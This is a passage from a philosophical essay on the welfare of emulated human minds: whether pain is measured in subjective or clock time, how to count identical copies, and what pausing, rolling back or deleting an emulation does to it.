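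The first is that shorter frames capture more detail. Suppose a pain flickers between intensities of 0 and 10, and the badness of pain rises with the square of its intensity. A mind with long frames might feel a steady 5, with a badness of 25. A mind with short frames would feel the 0s and 10s separately, with an average badness of 50. Mogensen points out that this makes no difference to a steady pain, and that nobody knows whether coarse frames average pain this way. It would also make little difference to Ines, because speeding up her brain model speeds up any flicker in her pain by the same amount.

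The second is that frames have gaps between them. Suppose each conscious moment lasts *x* milliseconds and an unconscious gap of *y* milliseconds follows it. The sufferer then feels pain for only *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. If felt time slows because the moments come closer together, pain fills more of each hour, which is clearly worse. But it can't fill more than the whole hour, so the most that this can multiply the pain by is:

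(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

If the moments and the gaps last 50 milliseconds each, the limit is 2. A limit of 1,000 would require a gap of almost 50 seconds after each 50-millisecond moment, and nobody's waking experience has gaps that long. Mogensen adds that the explanation gives up the idea it was supposed to support, since a pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time.

The limit does not matter for an emulation, because the gaps speed up too. At 1,000 times normal speed, a 50-millisecond moment and its gap both shrink to 0.05 milliseconds, so pain still fills half of the hour. If we add up painful clock time, then, Ines suffers the same amount per hour at high speed as at normal speed.

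A defender of subjective time could answer this objection by supposing that conscious moments take no time. Their total length would then be zero however many there were, so the only sensible measure would be their number, and 1,000 times as many painful moments would be 1,000 times as much pain. But there is no evidence that experience consists of instants, and it is hard to see what in the brain would correspond to them, since even a single neuron takes time to fire.

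### Simone's life at different speeds

Someone who agrees with Mogensen about both theories can still accept Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, because it is not about how time feels. They can say that a fast emulation goes through more mental life in an hour, whether or not the hour feels long. Mogensen addresses this idea with a thought experiment that many people find convincing.

In a thought experiment Mogensen discusses, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from her birth to her death. People then use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times, at different speeds. One run takes decades and another takes less than an hour. If she lived to 80, a one-hour run would be about 700,000 times normal speed. Mogensen grants, for the sake of argument, that every run produces a person with the same experiences as Simone.

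Mogensen denies that we have a good reason to think all these lives go equally well as far as their feelings are concerned, and he answers two arguments that they do. He accepts that if they did, clock time couldn't be the right measure, because the runs differ enormously in clock time.

#### Lives that feel the same

The first argument, as Vacchablogga states it, is that two experiences have the same value if they feel exactly the same to have. None of the Simones could tell from the inside which run she was in, so the speed makes no difference to the value of her experience.

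Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences that stretch over time to feel the same. We have to compare them moment by moment, so we need to know which moments to pair. If we pair them by the clock, then half an hour into the one-hour run Simone is 40, while half an hour into a run lasting decades she is a newborn, and those moments feel nothing alike. If we pair the moments at which she is the same age, they match perfectly. But then we have assumed that subjective time is the right way to pair them, which is what the argument was meant to show.

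We might avoid choosing by saying that two experiences feel the same if there is any way of pairing up their moments so that every pair matches, but Mogensen has a counterexample. In the first case, a mind exists for one second in steady pain, with a memory that reaches back only a few milliseconds. In the second, the same mind is in the same pain for two seconds. If we pair each moment *t* of the short pain with the moment 2*t* of the long one, every pair matches, because every moment in both is the same. By this test the two pains feel the same, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

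The example defeats this version of the argument, but it doesn't count against subjective time. If both minds run at the same speed, the two-second pain is also twice as long in subjective time, so both views agree that it is worse. Twice as much goes on in the mind during the longer pain. In Simone's case, no run contains more mental activity than another, since each goes through the same neural events once.

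#### The same computation

The other argument appeals to the fact that every run carries out the same computation. The standard mathematical model of computation, the Turing machine, represents a computation as a sequence of states, with no set duration for each. So if a mind is a computation, its speed can't matter.

Mogensen replies that this mistakes an omission in the model for a fact about minds. Real thinking takes time, and critics of computational theories have long complained that Turing machines leave this out. Defenders usually respond by adding timing to the model. If a complete account of the mind has to include time, its absence from the original model doesn't show that time is irrelevant.

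A defender of subjective time can replace the Turing machine with two brains, one in which every physical process happens twice as fast as in the other. Mogensen's reply would be much the same, since describing everything except the speed doesn't show that speed is unimportant. But a theory of the mind needs time because a brain depends on how fast some processes are compared with others. Signals have to arrive together, for example, and a hand has to move before a falling mug hits the floor. When an operator speeds up the whole of Simone's life, including her surroundings, none of these relative speeds changes. The need for time in our theories therefore gives us little reason to think that overall speed matters, though Mogensen is right that this doesn't prove overall speed is unimportant.

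#### Counting what happens or timing how long it lasts

The disagreement may come down to whether pain is more like an event or a state. A brain run at half speed takes twice as long to complete a given train of thought, but its neurons fire the same number of times. If we measure pain the same way, by how much painful mental activity takes place, every Simone has the same amount.

But we measure other things by how long they last. One bath can stay hot for twice as long as another, but it would be odd to ask how much hotness took place in each. If being in pain is like being hot, the slow Simone has more pain because hers lasts longer.

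One could try to settle this by asking how much pain happens to a person, rather than how much pain the universe contains. If a person is essentially a stream of thoughts, then a faster mind has more of a person in each second of pain. The obvious reply is that a person is made up of feelings at least as much as thoughts, which brings back the question of how to measure a feeling.

### Slow running and frequent pausing

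The clock-time view has a difficulty of its own, which is especially clear for minds that run on computers. Suppose Ines has a headache and the operator wants to run her at half speed. He could alternate between running her at full speed for a millisecond and pausing her for a millisecond. It seems clear that the pauses don't hurt, since otherwise an emulation paused overnight in the middle of a headache would have a headache all night. So Ines's headache would contain no more painful time than it would at full speed, although it would take twice as long.

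Ordinary computers slow down in almost the same way. When an engineer lowers a processor's clock rate, its transistors switch as fast as before but wait longer for the next tick. Someone who measures pain by clock time has to decide whether those waits count. If the waits don't count, running a mind on a slower clock adds nothing to its pain, as the subjective view implies. If they do, that person needs to explain why a nanosecond's wait counts but an overnight wait doesn't.

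Mogensen could answer this with his suggestion that consciousness might work like a modern display, which holds each image until the next one replaces it. Perhaps a mind goes on feeling the last thing it felt until it gets an update. But then he would have to say how long a mind can hold a feeling, and any limit looks arbitrary.

Despite this difficulty, one can still defend clock time if an engineer speeds up a mind by using transistors that switch faster. The active time then shrinks too, so one could still say that the mind suffers less. But an engineer can also add more processors, as Hanson expects firms to do. Ignoring any losses from splitting the work, the computers then do as much switching in one hour at 1,000 times normal speed as in 1,000 hours at normal speed. If suffering is measured by clock time, Ines's suffering for a given piece of work would depend on which upgrade the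 firm had bought, although she could never notice the difference.

### One fast mind or a thousand ordinary ones

Suppose a firm has 1,000 hours of tedious checking to do. It can run one emulation at 1,000 times normal speed for an hour, or 1,000 emulations at normal speed for an hour. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, the computing costs the same either way. To avoid the question of whether the experiences of identical copies add up, assume the 1,000 emulations are copies of different people with different clients.

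One emulated mind could do tedious work for an hour at 1,000 times normal speed, or a thousand minds could each do it for an hour at normal speed. Measured in subjective time, both options contain 1,000 hours of tedium. Measured in clock time, the fast mind has one hour of tedium and the thousand minds have 1,000 hours between them, so the second option is 1,000 times worse.

Equal totals don't have to be equally bad. The fast mind gets almost six weeks of tedium without a break, while each of the thousand gets an hour. Many people would think it worse for one person to bear it all, especially if the tedium were serious pain. Someone who thinks this and measures by subjective time should choose the thousand minds, while someone who measures by clock time should choose the fast one, because by that measure it suffers for only an hour. They therefore disagree about what the firm should do as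 well as about the size of the harm.

The earlier example of Ines's best hour, restarted 2,000 times, avoids this complication. Whether the firm runs the instances side by side at normal speed or one after another at 1,000 times normal speed, each spends one subjective hour on its own tax returns and remembers nothing of the others' work. If tedium is measured by clock time, the firm causes 2,000 hours of it by running the instances side by side, but only two by running them in sequence. It is hard to believe that changing the schedule could spare the workers 99.9 per cent of their boredom when none of them would experience anything different.

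Measuring welfare by clock time also has strange implications for pleasure. Hanson suggests retiring old workers by running them very slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, a worker who spent 30 calendar years in retirement would experience about 11 days. Measured by clock time, those 11 days are as good as 30 years of comfortable retirement at normal speed, for a thousandth of the price. On this measure, a charity with a fixed computing budget should keep slowing down contented minds so that it can run more of them, until it has no memory left to store more.

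Perhaps the most persuasive argument for measuring suffering by subjective time is a hypothetical choice. Ines, an emulated person, needs a painful repair. She can have one hour of agony at normal speed, or half an hour at 1,000 times normal speed, which she would experience as 500 hours, or about three weeks. The second option is half as bad by clock time, but almost anyone in her position would much prefer the first.

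Mogensen's partial answer is that three weeks of agony would also bring dread, exhaustion and despair. If those made each moment at least twice as bad, even someone who measured by clock time could prefer the normal hour. But if a doctor could prevent the despair, so that each moment hurt exactly as much as in the normal hour, the three weeks would still look far worse. Anyone who measures by clock time has to treat that reaction as a mistake.

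Subjective time fits our reactions to these cases much better, at least for emulations. But part of Mogensen's challenge remains, because the cases don't explain why subjective time should be the right measure. They mainly show that the alternative is hard to accept. He might say that we react this way because we imagine three weeks of ordinary clock time, the only kind anyone has experienced.

### What could count as evidence

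Asking an emulation wouldn't show whether it gains or suffers more per hour when it runs faster. If its surroundings speed up with it, it goes through the same steps at every speed, so it would describe a headache in the same words whether it ran fast or slow.

Research on human perception could settle some of the factual questions, such as whether experience comes in frames and whether there are gaps between them, but the evidence is still mixed. The experiment with shifting lines suggests frames of about 450 milliseconds, while another theory links frames to a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second, which would make them about 100 milliseconds long. Mogensen also cites a review that finds the case for frames unpersuasive. A clear result would show how much of our waking time we are conscious, but that would matter little for an emulation if its moments and gaps speed up together.

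Animals are the nearest thing we have to minds that run at different speeds. Jason Schukraft, whose 2020 work Mogensen draws on, asked whether some animals experience more subjective time in a day than we do, in which case we may underestimate how much welfare their lives contain. One clue is how fast a light has to flicker before it looks steady. For humans this is about 60 times a second, for a small bird called the pied flycatcher 146, and for honeybees, dragonflies and flies between 200 and 350. But a fly could detect faster flicker without having more pain per minute. The test would be even less useful for an emulation. With a fast enough camera, Ines at 1,000 times normal speed would see flicker at up to 60,000 flashes a second, but this would only reflect the speed the operator had set.

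The moral question may remain open even when all the facts are known, so a firm might have to act while unsure. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that subjective time is the right measure. An hour of pain by the clock at 1,000 times normal speed would then count, on average, as 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 hours of pain at normal speed. Even a firm that mostly agrees with Mogensen would therefore have a strong reason not to let a fast emulation suffer.

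The same arithmetic can mislead when a mind runs slowly. Thirty years of retirement at a thousandth of normal speed gives a mind about 11 days of subjective time. A firm that was 90 per cent sure that subjective time is what matters would still value that retirement at about three years, almost entirely because of the 10 per cent chance that clock time matters instead. In both calculations, the view that gives the bigger number dominates the result, even if the firm thinks that view is unlikely. That is a good reason to be cautious about causing pain at high speed, but it doesn't justify calling the slow retirement generous.

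## How to count the welfare of many copies

Suppose the firm runs Ines through an hour of work with a bad headache, then restores the checkpoint and runs the same hour again. The same e-mails arrive at the same moments and the computer draws the same random numbers, so every step of the second run matches the first. The firm could also run both hours side by side on two machines. Nobody has ever had to decide whether two such hours are twice as bad as one, because no two people have ever been in exactly the same state.

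In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom names the two possible answers to how many experiences two brains in identical states have. According to duplication, there are two experiences that feel the same. According to unification, there is only one, and the second brain is another physical basis for it. Bostrom sets aside how many people there are, since one person might have two headaches at once, or two people might share a headache.

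### Two headaches or one

If unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no pain, so concern about suffering gives us no reason to avoid it. A torturer could defend himself by pointing out that an exact copy of his victim's brain state already existed somewhere else. Bostrom finds this far-fetched and takes it as a reason to accept duplication.

He also argues from cosmology that if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely, chance will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under unification, every possible pain would then exist whatever we did, and nobody could cause or prevent one. On a mailing list in 2008, a reader who signed himself Bruno called this "wishful thinking". The objection has some force, because an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. Duplication also has a problem in an infinite universe, since adding one headache to infinitely many leaves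 the total infinite. But under duplication, the firm can still have caused a headache that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

Bostrom's argument from evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few astronomers with faulty instruments would read 3.1. We trust our own reading because accurate readings should be far more common than mistaken ones. Under unification, each possible experience exists only once, so readings of 2.7 are no more common than readings of 3.1, and our reading is no evidence of the true temperature. Unification would also undermine the evidence that the universe is infinite, which comes from the same sort of observation.

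It would also be odd if your having any experience depended on brains in other galaxies. Under unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that no other brain had been in, and stop at 10:34.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and surgeons who swap them one small piece at a time. If you are one of the brains, there is no moment when you cross the table, yet you finish at the other end. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

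*Replication Ethics* (2019), by the physicist Adrian Kent, offers a better case for unification. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then the machinery shouldn't affect it, and neither should the number of machines. People who believe in emulation already think that a mind is a pattern, and copying a pattern doesn't create a second one. But a pattern on a disk feels nothing until a computer runs it, so each run may count as a separate experience, just as each playing of a song is a separate performance.

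If an experience is more like a performance than a novel, duplication is the natural view. Bostrom and Shulman accept duplication in their *Propositions*, saying that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal.

### Splitting one computer into two

To find out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a mind in a virtual world, and splits it lengthwise. He begins with a single copper wire:

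1. Current flows along the wire.
2. We imagine a plane running down the middle of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. Someone pulls the two halves apart and moves them far away from each other.

Dividing every wire, memory cell and logic gate in half with insulation turns one computer into two. The second experience must appear when the insulation goes in, because it can't be created by imagining a plane between the halves or by moving them apart once they already work separately. Before the insulation goes in, if something blocked the top half of a wire, current would flow through the bottom half instead. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs. On this account, there are two minds when either could have run differently while the other stayed the same.

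Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that idle machinery can't affect experience will find this uncomfortable, because no current would have crossed during the actual run even without the insulation.

A computer can also be partly split. Suppose engineers double every logic gate but join each pair's outputs before the next gate. The halves then never act separately for longer than one operation, which is far too simple to produce an experience. But if a doubled section is large enough and stays separate long enough to produce an experience by itself, Bostrom thinks this part of the experience happens twice.

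How copies are counted could matter to a firm that runs Ines, an emulated mind, on two machines to catch errors. If the machines compare results after every operation and correct each other, she probably has one headache. If they run independently and compare only the finished tax return, she has two.

Bostrom argues that a computer with unreliable parts could produce a fraction of an experience. Suppose each logic gate in a computer has a 99 per cent chance of giving the right output, because of its basic physics and not because a separate fault sometimes disables it. On a very lucky run, every gate gives the right output, and the computer goes through the same steps as a reliable one. The run would produce an experience if the gates were perfectly reliable, but not if their outputs were random, because a series of accidents isn't a computation.

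We can lower the gates' reliability gradually between these extremes. Bostrom finds it implausible that the whole experience would vanish at one exact level, and no part of it would vanish before the rest, since all the gates are equally unreliable. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly, so a system might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. Similarly, leaky insulation between two half-computers could produce something between one mind and two.

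A headache in 0.85 of a mind would feel no milder than one in a whole mind. There would be less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether a run that follows the program only by luck counts as running it. Bostrom answers that fractions could then make our vague concept of a mind more precise. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open the related question of whether equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are.

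Fractions would rarely arise in practice. With gates that are 99 per cent reliable, a run of 1,000 operations would be free of errors only about once in 23,000 attempts, so nobody would run an emulation on them. But Bostrom uses fractions against Chalmers's replacement argument. Chalmers assumed that fading experience would change in character, such as from bright red to pink, and that the patient ought to notice. Bostrom replies that if only the amount of experience fades, the patient has nothing to notice. This weakens the argument, but Chalmers's silicon neurons are supposed to be as reliable as the originals, so it isn't clear why the amount would fall.

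### Whether a repeated good life is worth as much

Even if every run produces its own experience, repeated good experiences might not add value in proportion to their number. Kent imagines Alice, who is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Technicians can scan her and other patients like her and emulate the rest of their lives in rich virtual worlds that nobody outside will ever observe. They have enough computing power for *N* lives, all equally good. They can run the same life of Alice *N* times or give *N* patients one life each, and either way they can do the runs in parallel or in series.

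Kent sees no reason to prefer parallel runs to serial ones, as long as all of them are certain to finish. The choice between running Alice *N* times and running *N* different patients once each is harder. If each life has value *V* and values add up, both options are worth *NV*, so the technicians should run Alice every time because one scan costs less than *N* scans.

Kent finds that hard to accept. He calls the view that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives "replication inferiority", and the view that they are worth no more than a single run "replication futility". Someone can hold either view while agreeing that every Alice enjoys her life as much as the first. Perhaps a good life is worth creating partly for what it adds to the world, and an exact repeat adds nothing new. Kent says he might be happy to be promised an extra year as an emulation, but his gratitude for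 an exact repeat of that year would be "at best muted".

He also considers other explanations. We value an eleventh orange less than the first because we get tired of oranges, but no Alice remembers her earlier lives, so she can't get tired of them. It might be unjust to give Alice *N* lives and the other patients none. That is a good reason to choose the other patients, but it doesn't show that Alice's later lives are worth less.

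Kent finds some support in Derek Parfit, who thought that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the total years lived. The support is weak, because the two people would live different lives in the same world, and Parfit didn't explain why the extra years counted for so little.

The intuition also seems much weaker for bad lives. If the technicians had put Alice through a year of agony, few people would say that doing it again would make no difference. Each run contains someone who needs the pain to stop, and her need is just as urgent even if someone else has already had the same one. But if the technicians decline to repeat a happy life, nobody is left wanting it. So one can count every copy's pain in full and still doubt that repeated good lives add value in proportion to their number.

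Suppose each run of Alice's life contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad. If repeating the good adds nothing but the bad adds up, *N* runs are worth 10 − *N* in total. Eleven runs would then be worse than none, which is awkward because every Alice was glad to be alive. Replication inferiority avoids this result if each repeat of the good still counts for more than the bad that comes with it.

### Ten thousand instances and one shared minute

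Suppose the firm starts 10,000 instances of Ines from one checkpoint, and each has a headache for an hour. For the first minute, they all see the same empty desk and use the same random numbers. Then each receives a different client's accounts. If all the minutes hurt equally, the totals in minutes of pain are:

| | First minute | Next 59 minutes | Whole hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 10,000 | 590,000 | 600,000 |
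| Unification | 1 | 590,000 | 590,001 |

For the first minute, the total is almost seven days of pain under duplication and one minute under unification, a difference of a factor of 10,000. But unification merges only identical experiences, so once the instances are reading different accounts, their pain is added separately under both views. The totals differ by 1.7 per cent over the whole hour and by 0.2 per cent over an eight-hour shift. The choice of view matters much more for instances that last two minutes, because the total under unification is then about half the total under duplication.

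Someone could extend unification to parts of experiences and say that 10,000 copies of Ines reading different accounts still share one headache. This would prolong the disagreement only a little, because what each copy reads affects how her head feels, so the headaches would soon differ too.

Unification also gives the firm strange incentives. If the operator let each instance draw its own random numbers, the instances would differ from the start. On this view, there would then be 10,000 times as much pain in the first minute, though no instance would notice a change. A firm that believed in unification should keep its workers identical through anything unpleasant, then introduce small differences as soon as things improved.

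The firm can avoid the problem by running the shared minute once and copying Ines afterwards, as Shulman suggests for reading a client's accounts. There is then one minute of pain on either view, and the firm saves 9,999 minutes of computing.

Kent's doubts about repeated good lives still apply when branches have diverged only slightly. If two identical lives are worth little more than one, it would be strange if changing the shade of one pixel in one of them nearly doubled their combined value. He argues that any discount for identical lives must therefore apply to very similar ones too. Applying it would require a measure of how different two lives are, which he doesn't have.

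Such a measure could be dangerous, because people could use it to discount the lives of any group whose members they thought were all alike. Kent suggests that a sensible measure might treat any two living humans as infinitely different. But it's hard to say how such a measure should treat 10,000 Ineses with different tax returns, who are more alike than any two humans have ever been.

### Files, instances, branches and people

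The number of Ineses in this example depends on what we count:

| Unit | After 30 seconds | After 30 minutes | After the firm ends every instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running instance | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Running branch with a different history | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Person | 1 or 10,000 | 1 or 10,000 | 0 or 1 |

To measure the copies' welfare, we need to know how many instances are running, for how long, and how well each is doing. The number of files shows how many different minds a firm could start, but files themselves have no feelings. The number of people might matter for votes or debts.

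Recent work on language models faces the same problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself is one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. That may help a court decide who is liable for damage, but 10,000 copies of Ines could share the same aims and still each have a separate headache. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the view that a mind belongs to the lasting character a model shows across many conversations, to which the main objection is that nothing psychological connects one conversation to another. Ines's branches are partly connected, because they share all her memories up to the checkpoint but none formed after it.

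Counting people could also miss short-lived workers. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that an instance lasting only a few minutes could be sentient, but it treats personhood as requiring more stability.

Population estimates depend heavily on what counts as one mind. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they have experiences. He counts them mostly by the roles they fill, so one model on one group of chips counts as a hundred minds if it talks to its users as a hundred virtual friends. His median forecast rises from about 5 million in 2030 to 1.3 billion in 2050. Very few of these would be emulations, which he mentions mainly as one way to make avatars of the dead.

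Shiller also estimates the number of digital minds from the supply of computing. In his moderate scenario for 2050, digital minds use 0.1 per cent of the world's AI computing. That would be enough to run about 32 million minds at once if each needed as much computing as a human brain, or 23 billion, about 700 times as many, if each needed only as much as a small language model from 2023. The estimate of 32 million is more relevant to emulations, but it may still be too high, because copying a particular brain in detail could take more computing than matching its abilities.

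Running time also affects the comparison. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week, while a virtual researcher would live through ten subjective years in each calendar year. Each counts as one mind, but the researcher would have about 280 times as much subjective time. When he weights his average forecasts by running time and by how mind-like each system seems, researchers and employees become the largest groups. This weighted count is closer to a measure of welfare than a headcount is, though a system could seem mind-like without being able to suffer.

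### One long run or many short ones

An employer who needs 2,000 hours of work from Ines, an emulated mind, could run her continuously or restart her best hour 2,000 times. If each run counts as a separate worker, the second option involves 2,000 workers instead of one, but the amount of work is the same.

If duplication is true and welfare adds up, the employer should compare how good the hours are in each case. If Ines enjoys her best hour, 2,000 of them could easily be better than a long run full of tired afternoons. But if even her best hour is tedious, the short runs repeat that tedium without the evenings off that might have made up for it.

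Unification changes this comparison very little, because each instance checks a different tax return. If the instances share an identical first minute, unification removes about 33 of the 2,000 hours. It makes a large difference only if the firm repeats exactly the same task under the same conditions, as it might when testing software, because those repeats would then add no suffering.

If the work is pleasant, replication inferiority implies that the short runs do less good than a continuous working year. The 2,000 instances all start from the same Tuesday morning, in the same mood and with the same plans, so their hours are far more alike than the hours of a year. On this view, the employer couldn't claim that running all 2,000 did 2,000 times as much good as running one. If the work is unpleasant, though, someone who counts repeated pain in full wouldn't discount the harm in the same way.

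These totals exclude any harm from ending an instance. If stopping Ines after an hour is bad for her in itself, the employer who restarts her causes that harm 2,000 times.

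## What pausing, rolling back and deleting do to a mind

An operator can end one of Ines's instances painlessly and, a moment later, start another with the same memories of Monday. It is hard to say what is wrong with this, if anything, partly because "death" covers several losses that people have rarely had to tell apart. Sandberg, quoted in Live Science, says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always ends a person's experience and identity for good. He thinks emulations could have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", as when an accident destroys an emulation and a backup restores it without its latest memories.

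### Three things to lose

Pausing, rolling back or deleting Ines might affect the experiences she has already had, the memories and character she has formed since her last checkpoint, or the life she would have had next.

| | Experiences already had | Memories and character since the checkpoint | Future life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then restart | Unchanged | Kept | Delayed |
| Rollback, discarding the latest state | Unchanged | Lost | Replaced by a future that starts from the checkpoint |
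| Deleting one copy among many | Unchanged | Lost, if that copy had a history of its own | Lost for that copy, while the others carry on |
| Deleting the last copy | Unchanged | Lost, along with everything earlier | Lost |

The first column is the same in every row because nobody can alter the past. Even if an operator removes every trace of Tuesday from Ines, she will still have lived through it.

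Pausing is the mildest of these interventions, and it resembles an existing surgical procedure. *Killed by bad philosophy* describes an operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to 10 degrees Celsius and stop the blood flow for an hour. During that hour, his neurons stop communicating and he meets most of the legal requirements for death. If the surgeons revive him, few people would say that he had died and someone else had taken his place. A paused emulation is in less danger than the patient because it has no cells that need oxygen.

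After a 30-year pause, Ines would find her clients retired, her knowledge of tax law useless and some of her friends dead. She also might never wake up. If the owner has a 1 per cent chance each year of going bankrupt or losing the file, her chance of surviving a 50-year pause is about 60 per cent. A pause that never ends takes away her whole future, just as death would, and when a pause begins, nobody may know whether it will end.

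### A hundred months, one of them remembered

Suppose a firm is comparing training courses using Ines, an emulated mind. The operator starts her from a checkpoint, runs her through 30 subjective days of one course, then rolls her back and tries another. He does a hundred runs and keeps only the last.

The runs total 3,000 days of experience, or about 8.2 years, but the Ines who comes out at the end remembers only 30 days. At 1,000 times human speed, they take three days of clock time.

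Philosophers dispute whether one person lived for 8.2 years or a hundred people lived for a month each, but the amount of experience is the same either way. The memories and changes in character from 99 of the months are gone, along with whatever Ines learned and any friendships she made. Her future is harder to assess. The last Ines still has all of hers, unless the firm promised her a fixed amount of running time and counts every run towards it. If it promised 50 subjective years, for example, the 99 discarded months have used up about 16 per cent of them. The other 99 instances have no future, unless the last one's future counts as theirs too.

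### Suffering that nobody remembers

If Ines has a migraine for an hour every day, the hundred runs contain 3,000 hours of migraine, but she remembers only 30. Her honest account of the training would understate those hours by a factor of a hundred.

The rollbacks did not undo the other 2,970 hours. Going back to a save point changes the computer's current state, but the migraines still happened. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who say that someone running a simulated world could "change the past by going back to a save point", which is a natural but inaccurate way to describe it.

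Pain is bad for a person while she is in it, even if she later forgets it. A writer quoted in *bias towards the future*, a collection of quotations, remembers what someone told him about the sodium pentothal his wife had during childbirth: "It doesn't make it hurt less, it just keeps you from remembering afterward." If pain mattered only when the sufferer later remembered it, a doctor would have no reason to give a painkiller to a screaming patient who was about to forget everything. It would also be hard to explain why any pain matters in the long run, since everyone eventually dies and remembers nothing.

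Forgetting can still do some good. *Old Age and the Preference for the Future* describes a hypothetical hospital that gives patients an amnesia drug because they must undergo an excruciating procedure without anaesthetic, and the memory could leave them with post-traumatic stress. The drug spares them the nightmares, but they still feel the pain of the procedure. Similarly, each run of Ines benefits from starting without any dread left over from the last one, but she still goes through the migraine.

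The best-known case of this kind seems at first to support the opposite view. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines waking up in a hospital where surgeons operate without anaesthetic and then give patients a drug to make them forget. His nurse can't remember whether he is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would much prefer to have had the ten-hour operation already, and many readers agree. Savulescu, in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, puts a version of the case to doctors.

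The patient is relieved more because the pain is over than because he has forgotten it, so his relief doesn't show that ten forgotten hours matter less than one hour still to come. If he could choose before either operation, he would choose the one-hour version, and so would any decent surgeon choosing for him. His preference changes once the pain is in the past, although the amount of pain stays the same. *Why are people so darn past biased?* also argues that there are limits to how far Parfit's case generalises, because its experiment found far more bias towards the past than an earlier study had.

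So when the last Ines learns about the other 2,970 hours, she might reasonably say that at least they're behind her. The firm can't say that, because it made its decision before each run, when the pain was still to come.

A rollback can leave no trace in Ines, whereas Parfit's patient would have stitches and a hospital chart. *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* repeats a stranger version of the question from Aaronson's 2014 talk. If someone tortures a simulated person on a reversible computer and then runs every step backwards, did the torture happen, and what does the "untorture" feel like? The question is serious under Aaronson's conjecture that consciousness requires lasting, irreversible events. Without that conjecture, the torture happened, and running it backwards might even add more torture. An ordinary rollback doesn't raise this puzzle, because the operator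 overwrites the state instead of reversing the steps.

Sandberg told Live Science that it is an open question whether an emulation could volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment if a backup would replace the copy that suffered. The backup makes the experiment much less lethal but no less painful. Today's rules forbid people to experiment on themselves in this way because some things are considered never acceptable for science, though Sandberg notes that views about acceptable risk have changed before.

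### Rollback as amnesia

On the most favorable view of a rollback, Ines survives it and forgets a month. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), a post on his blog, Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot named Shriya who pays for a yearly backup and then dies in a parachuting accident. A week later she is restored from a backup made five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her housemate tells her what she missed, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to losing progress in a video game and suggests it may be why Shriya was so willing to jump.

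People already go through small versions of rollback. Parfit describes taking sleeping pills that erase his memory of the last half-hour before sleep. During that half-hour he remembers his past as usual, but the person who wakes up will remember nothing he thinks or feels in it. Nobody mourns this loss as a death. Parfit calls his situation during the half-hour being on a psychological branch-line.

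The case is stronger if the rollback is gradual. While Ines dozes overnight, the operator could change the numbers in her model step by step from their day-30 values to their checkpoint values. Each step would erase a little of the month, and none would look like a killing. By morning she would be in exactly the state that an instant rollback produces. Chalmers makes a similar argument about uploading. He argues that if a person can survive having her brain replaced over years, it is hard to see why she couldn't survive it over hours, seconds or all at once. He allows two replies, that the intermediate stages may be what lets a person survive, and that survival may come in degrees.

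The comparison with amnesia runs into trouble when the firm does its hundred runs side by side. It starts a hundred instances from the checkpoint, gives each a different course, and ends all but one after 30 days. Nobody would say that the remaining Ines had forgotten the other 99 months, since she never lived them. Yet each instance goes through exactly the same steps as it would if the runs were done in sequence. If ending an instance is killing when another Ines is already running, it is odd to call it forgetting when the next Ines starts a second later.

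Schwitzgebel has Shriya make the same argument. Police want to charge her with a crime that her earlier self committed in July, after the March backup from which she was restored. She replies that if someone had installed the backup in a second body immediately, the second Shriya would have been innocent of anything the first did in July. Her own case, she argues, differs only in that the backup was installed later.

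One can still regard restoring Ines as amnesia rather than death by accepting a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whoever is most closely related to her afterwards. The restored Ines is then the same person unless she has a rival. Chalmers points out that many people find this unacceptable, because whether you survive would depend on things that have nothing to do with you. On the evening of day 30, Ines would have to find out what was running on the computer in the next room to know whether she was about to die or only forget. The theory also requires one continuer to be closest. A person who uploads without destroying his brain can point to his body and say that he is the original, but nothing comparable distinguishes two instances started from the same file.

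Hanson compares ending a spur to forgetting part of a day, which is the least convincing use of the amnesia analogy. In his example of a plumber, the copies all work at the same time. The one who carries on has forgotten nothing, because other copies did the other jobs.

### Rollback as the death of a branch

The opposite view is that the Ines of day 30 is a subject with her own history, and she dies when the operator ends her. The restored Ines is another continuation of the same past. On this view, there are 99 deaths in the example. Someone who thinks of Ines as all of her branches together would see these as partial deaths, in Sandberg's phrase, but for each instance that ends, all experience stops.

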